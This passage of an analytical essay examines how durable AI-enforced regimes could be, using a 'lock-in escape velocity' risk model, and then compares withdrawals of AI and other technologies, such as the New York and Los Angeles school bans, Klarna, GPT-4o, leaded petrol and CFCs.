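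These systems might still change as they learned. The institution could keep an unaltered copy of the original system and consult it on important decisions, or reset the working copies regularly. It could also have several copies vote on each decision. If each copy independently makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about once in 3,400 decisions and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Storing copies in many places would protect them against fires and earthquakes.

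Voting helps only if the copies make different mistakes. If all of them learned the same wrong idea during training, they would all vote for it. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about preventing such changes in goals than about preserving information. They also assume that developers can make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

They argue that an institution of this kind could last for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. They do not predict that those powers would agree. William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks that a single country could also create such an institution within its own borders, and that two countries could use AI to enforce a treaty if each could check how the other's systems worked.

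### Holding power one step at a time

A group that wanted to rule forever would not need the means to do so at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use that time to find a way to hold it for another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how the risk of losing power changes. If the leaders have a constant 10% chance of losing power in each ten-year period, the chance that they survive 20 periods is

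0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

If the risk starts at 10% and halves in every period, the chance that they never lose power is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%.

Most of the danger comes early, and the later risks are so small that even infinitely many of them add up to little. This holds only if the risk falls fast enough and never levels off above zero.

| Risk of losing power in each period | Still in power after 20 periods | After 100 | After 1,000 |
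|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 12% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| Starts at 10% and halves, but never goes below 1% | 70% | 31% | 0.004% |
| 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, …) | 69% | 59% | 47% |
| Starts at 10% and keeps halving | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the second row, a remaining risk of 1% makes permanent rule practically impossible, although it hardly affects the first 200 years. In the third row, the leaders will eventually lose power, but it may take an extremely long time.

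MacAskill's periods also get longer. If the first lasts ten years, each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, and each has a 10% risk, the leaders have a 48% chance of surviving seven periods, which cover 1,270 years. If every period lasted ten years, with the same risk, their chance of surviving that long would be about one in 650,000.

National constitutions have a half-life of 19 years, which implies a risk of about 31% per decade, much higher than any in the table. No known regime has kept halving its risk of collapse for centuries. The calculation shows what leaders would have to achieve, but it isn't evidence that they could.

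### What could still bring such a regime down

History gives a strong reason to doubt that a regime could last forever, since every empire that sought to do so has either ended or changed beyond recognition. MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. The comparison is fair, but it does not show whether human history is slowing down. Judging that requires looking at what has ended past regimes.

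Rivals have ended many authoritarian regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world government would have no foreign rivals, and MacAskill adds that several powers could each last indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. But the hardest obstacle to remove seems to be that somebody would first have to create the world government, against rivals who may have similar AI and strong reasons to stop it.

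Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. AI systems would not age, and medicine might keep human rulers alive for much longer. But Anders Sandberg calculated that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, since most dictators lose power in other ways. Ending ageing would therefore do little to make a regime last longer unless the regime could also prevent coups and revolts.

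An institution run by loyal AI would have less to fear from coups, because it would not need human soldiers. New inventions could still weaken it, as the printing press weakened the Catholic Church by helping Protestant ideas spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with overwhelming power could survive such surprises, and that the surprises would stop once people had invented everything important. The institution could also ban research, but this would leave it poorer than it might have been.

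Mistakes are harder to rule out. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast events so well that rulers would rarely lose power through an error. But rulers can reject good advice, and an AI whose forecasts have been accurate for 300 years may still be wrong about something unprecedented. A regime that wanted to last forever would have to eliminate this kind of remaining risk (second row of the table), including dangers that nobody had foreseen.

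So permanent rule seems much harder to achieve than Finnveden and colleagues suggest, but rule lasting several centuries is easier to imagine. The difference would matter little to people living under such a regime.

### Power on the reversibility scale

Voters or courts in a democracy can quickly make the police stop using face recognition. But where voters cannot remove a government that relies on the technology to stay in power, face recognition may remain in use until the government changes, which could take decades.

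AI companies' political influence would probably be slow to reverse. In 1906, the American government sued to break up Standard Oil, which controlled most of the country's oil refining, and the Supreme Court ordered the break-up five years later. Reversing AI companies' influence would take longer if many towns and pension funds had come to depend on the companies' success.

| Effect | Does it require much more capable AI? | Reversibility |
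|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition that voters or courts can stop | No | Fast |
| Police face recognition under a government that voters cannot remove | No | Slow to generational |
| AI companies' political influence in a democracy | No | Slow |
| People's loss of bargaining power after AI replaces most work | Yes | Generational, possibly permanent |
| A regime that AI enforces | Yes | Generational, possibly permanent |

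The ratings in the last two rows apply only if those effects happen. Until then, governments can help prevent them by keeping people in charge of police and armies, and voters can help by refusing to give any group control that voters could not later take back.

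## Uses of AI and other technologies that were withdrawn

Voters have persuaded some institutions to give up uses of AI, and companies have dropped others themselves. Governments have withdrawn older technologies, such as leaded petrol, that whole industries depended on. In several of these cases, the rule changed quickly but people's behaviour changed much less.

### Schools in New York and Los Angeles

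New York City's schools have restricted AI twice in four years. In January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the district blocked it on school devices and networks. Los Angeles had done so the month before, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). David Banks, New York's schools chancellor at the time, explained in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that schools could ask for access to ChatGPT, which was on the same list of restricted websites as YouTube and Netflix. In May 2023, Banks wrote that "knee-jerk" fear had led people to overlook the technology's potential, and the district began to encourage its use.

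The second ban came after a dispute with parents. In March 2026, a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, issued guidance that let teachers decide on most student use of AI. Thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium, and Samuels told principals to stop buying software while he reconsidered, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). On 2 September, the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's public school students, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

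Some AI remains in New York's schools. Teachers can use it to plan lessons but not to grade work, and students with disabilities keep the tools they need. Up to 50,000 high school students can join supervised trials, one of which involves about 15 minutes of AI use a week. An advisory group will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

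The Los Angeles school district went further and blocked generative AI for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools if they had taken a digital citizenship course, according to K-12 Dive. Senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, and some members of the elected school board first heard of it at a committee meeting (Blume, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, 2026). The moratorium applies only to district devices, and teachers can still use AI.

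Both cities replaced AI with ordinary lessons, which was easy because their schools still had teachers who had taught without chatbots a few years earlier. Lifting the restrictions may now be harder than it was in 2023. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition, because the parents and teachers who campaigned for the restrictions have formed lasting groups.

### Companies that brought people back

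In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank workers' union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime to handle them. Less than a month after announcing the cuts, the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. The cuts were easy to reverse because the staff had barely left. The bank continued to adopt AI, announcing a partnership with OpenAI that same August and later beginning to give its employees ChatGPT.

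Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that regretted replacing people with AI, but it reversed much less than its reputation suggests. In 2024, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company had stopped hiring. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

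The assistant's share of the work kept growing all the same. By late 2025, it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. The company also kept shrinking, from about 5,527 employees in 2022 to about 2,907 in 2025 (Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* gives these figures). Siemiatkowski told an interviewer in early 2026 that about 20% of employees leave each year and that Klarna relies on this to reduce its staff, Fortune (2026) reported. Three years of such departures without any hiring would leave

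5,527 × 0.8³ ≈ 2,830 people,

which is close to the actual number. Klarna could therefore halve its workforce without a mass layoff that a union might have challenged, as the Australian union did.

*Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) still listed Klarna, along with Ford, among companies bringing workers back. Klarna's customers can reach a person again, but the company did not restore its old workforce.

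### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users liked the older model's warm manner, and some regarded it as a friend or partner. Their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that share refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, it would be about 800,000 people.

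The protests delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by six months but could not prevent it, because OpenAI had never published the model's weights. Some users tried to recreate their companion through OpenAI's API, which still offered GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Most people had already moved to newer models, so the withdrawal changed which AI they used without changing how much they relied on AI.

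### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. American petrol stations had to start selling unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s, mainly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Refiners found other ways to prevent knocking, and drivers switched as they replaced their cars. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, though part of the fall happened because manufacturers had stopped sealing food cans with lead solder. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

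Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. The average American car was about seven years old when unleaded petrol took over, whereas many small planes are over 40. Some of their engines need very high octane fuel, and American regulators did not approve an unleaded fuel for all of them until 2022. The government and the industry now aim to eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030. In the United States, the additive has thus lasted more than a generation longer in aviation, where the machines are long-lived and a substitute was slow to arrive.

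### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs. Rich countries largely stopped producing them by 1996 and the rest of the world by 2010.

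Nearly 200 governments eventually joined the treaty to phase out CFCs, so reversal did not require a single decision-maker. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and some could profit from selling replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid many of the costs of poorer ones.

Some of the first replacements still damaged the ozone layer, though less, and many of the next generation were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to reduce in 2016. A UN scientific panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Rich countries took about a decade to stop producing the original chemicals, but the atmosphere will need several more decades to recover.

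### Covid contact-tracing apps

Dozens of governments introduced phone apps in 2020 that warned people who had been near someone with Covid. England and Germany shut down their warning systems in spring 2023, although critics had worried that the surveillance would outlast the pandemic. The systems didn't need a replacement because governments no longer asked people to trace their contacts. Many users had already stopped paying attention to the apps.

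Singapore's government had promised to use data from its contact-tracing system only to trace contacts, but disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police access to cases involving serious crimes. When the system closed in 2023, the government said it had deleted the data, except for some from a murder case. The German app stored its record of encounters on people's phones, so officials had much less data to keep or misuse.

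### What made withdrawal possible

The table compares four conditions that might explain why these withdrawals succeeded. Klarna is missing because it withdrew so little.

| Withdrawal | Substitute | Single decision-maker | Short-lived equipment | Surviving skills | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student AI in New York | Ordinary lessons | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 months from guidance to ban |
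| Australian bank's job cuts | Existing staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under a month |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Newer models | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 6 months |
| Leaded petrol for American cars | Unleaded petrol | Yes | Partly | Yes | About 20 years |
| CFCs in rich countries | Partial at first | No | Partly | New ones needed | 9 years from treaty to production ban |
| Contact-tracing apps | Not needed | Yes, in each country | Yes | Not needed | About 3 years from launch |

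A good enough substitute comes closest to being a necessary condition for withdrawal. Every institution discussed here had a substitute or could find one, unless it no longer needed the technology. The Pentagon could likewise stop using Anthropic's models because rival companies offered similar ones.

A single decision-maker made withdrawal faster, but the ozone treaty succeeded without one, though it needed long negotiations and money for poorer countries. Much of the difference in speed seems to come from how long the equipment lasts, since software can be shut off overnight but drivers keep their cars for years. Leaded petrol and CFCs also had far more suppliers and users than a school network does, so six cases are too few to separate these causes. The comparison between cars and small planes is more informative because both used the same additive.

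These cases tell us little about how much surviving skills matter, because wherever an institution needed the skills, they had survived. The US Navy's return to celestial navigation is better evidence that they matter. To see what happens without them, we would need a case such as a school that tried to give up AI after its last teacher with experience of working without it had retired.

### Why adoption can feel permanent

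People tend to prefer the arrangement they already have. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this tendency "status quo bias" in 1988. In their experiments, people choosing among options, such as investments for an inheritance, were more likely to pick an option when the question described it as the current arrangement. Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios in 2021 and found the bias in three of them.

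A survey of Californian electricity customers found a similar preference outside the laboratory. One group had a reliable supply and another had frequent power cuts. Researchers asked both groups to rank several combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second ranked their existing service first. Only about 6% of each group preferred the other group's service. Some customers may have adapted to their supply, for example by buying a generator, but the two groups seem unlikely to have had such different needs from the start.

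A school that has used AI tutors for three years may find it hard to imagine teaching without them, while a similar school that never bought them may see no need for them. Neither opinion is evidence of how hard it would be to stop using them. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, complained that technology companies present AI in early education as "not only inevitable, but necessary". A school can check whether it needs an AI tutor by asking whether it would buy one today if it did not already have one. If it would not, it is keeping the tutor out of habit or because removing it would be difficult.

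Opinion can also change soon after a contested policy takes effect. Before Stockholm began a trial charge for driving into the city centre in 2006, only about a third of residents supported it. After seven months of lighter traffic, a narrow majority voted to keep the charge, and support reached about 70% within a few years. These residents had learned that the charge worked, so their change of mind was not necessarily a bias.

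The psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018) found changes in opinion too quick for that explanation. People in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property more favourably just after it took effect than just before, when they already knew it was coming. Laurin argues that people rationalise a restriction once it becomes part of their present lives.

The same tendency could help a society accept the withdrawal of AI, because opposition that looks overwhelming beforehand may weaken once people are living with the change. But a majority may still oppose it. In Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, 57% of voters rejected a similar road charge in 2014, more than a year after it began, and the council kept it anyway because it needed the money.

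### When only the rule changes

A withdrawal can also reverse less than it appears to. If a school blocks a chatbot on its laptops, students can still use it at home. Suppose a 13-year-old uses AI for one hour a week at school and three hours on a phone. A perfectly enforced school ban would reduce the total by a quarter, or by an eighth if the student made up half the lost hour at home.

Los Angeles has no policy yet on students' use of personal devices. Many educators told Axios that no rule could stop children from using ChatGPT on their own devices (Axios, *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing*, 2025). In Ohio, the principal of Plymouth High School kept Google's Gemini chatbot switched off on school accounts but said nearly all his students already had it on their smartphones (Jiang, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*,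 2026).

Generative AI is also becoming part of software that schools bought for other reasons. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, said the technology was "hard to disentangle" from everyday tools. Presentation programs use it to suggest layouts, and Google Search uses it to summarise results. Los Angeles told students not to interact with these summaries, but a student who searches for the causes of a war will probably read the answer at the top of the page. Suppliers can reduce the problem. By November, Google was planning to give schools an "on/off" switch for AI, according to Education Week.

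People got around the older bans too. In the early 1980s, more than a tenth of American drivers whose cars required unleaded petrol were using the cheaper leaded kind. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some factories had been using it to make foam, and emissions fell again after the government cracked down. Scientists could detect the banned emissions by measuring the air, but a school district has no comparable way to measure what students do at home.

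An easy early reversal is also weak evidence that later ones will be easy. When New York's school district first blocked ChatGPT, hardly any teacher had planned a course around it, so the block disrupted very little. By 2026, the district had to make exceptions for students with disabilities, English learners and vocational courses. If it tries again in 2035, textbooks may assume that every student has an AI tutor, and young teachers may have had one themselves.

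### The withdrawals that never happened

Studying only cases that ended in withdrawal makes reversal look easier than it is. Suppose governments wanted to withdraw 200 technologies, of which 150 had a good substitute. They succeeded with 30 of those 150 and with two of the other 50. A substitute made success five times as likely, but 80% of the technologies with a substitute stayed in use. Someone who studied only the 32 successes could not work out either figure. They would find that 94% had a substitute, and might wrongly conclude that a substitute nearly guarantees success.

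Such a list would leave out asbestos, among other cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos in 1989, when many of them had substitutes. A court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type still in commercial use until 2024.

A fairer test would follow every attempt, as Davis and Weinstein did with the bombed Japanese cities. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland also blocked ChatGPT in early 2023, according to Mills Rodrigo. Researchers could list every district that did so, record when each lifted its ban, and measure how much AI its students used before, during and after the ban. They could also include districts where parents asked for a ban but didn't get one.

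### How reversible these uses were

Removing AI from school devices is fast, and so is reinstating staff whom an employer has just dismissed. Keeping students away from AI altogether would be slow at best, since it would require cooperation from parents, phone makers and search companies. An AI company can retire a closed model quickly and can bring it back if it has kept a copy.

Governments withdrew contact-tracing apps quickly once they no longer wanted them. Individual countries took a long time to end the use of leaded petrol and the production of CFCs, and the ozone layer will take more than a generation to recover. Leaded petrol is no longer sold for cars, but the brain damage it caused in people exposed as children is permanent.
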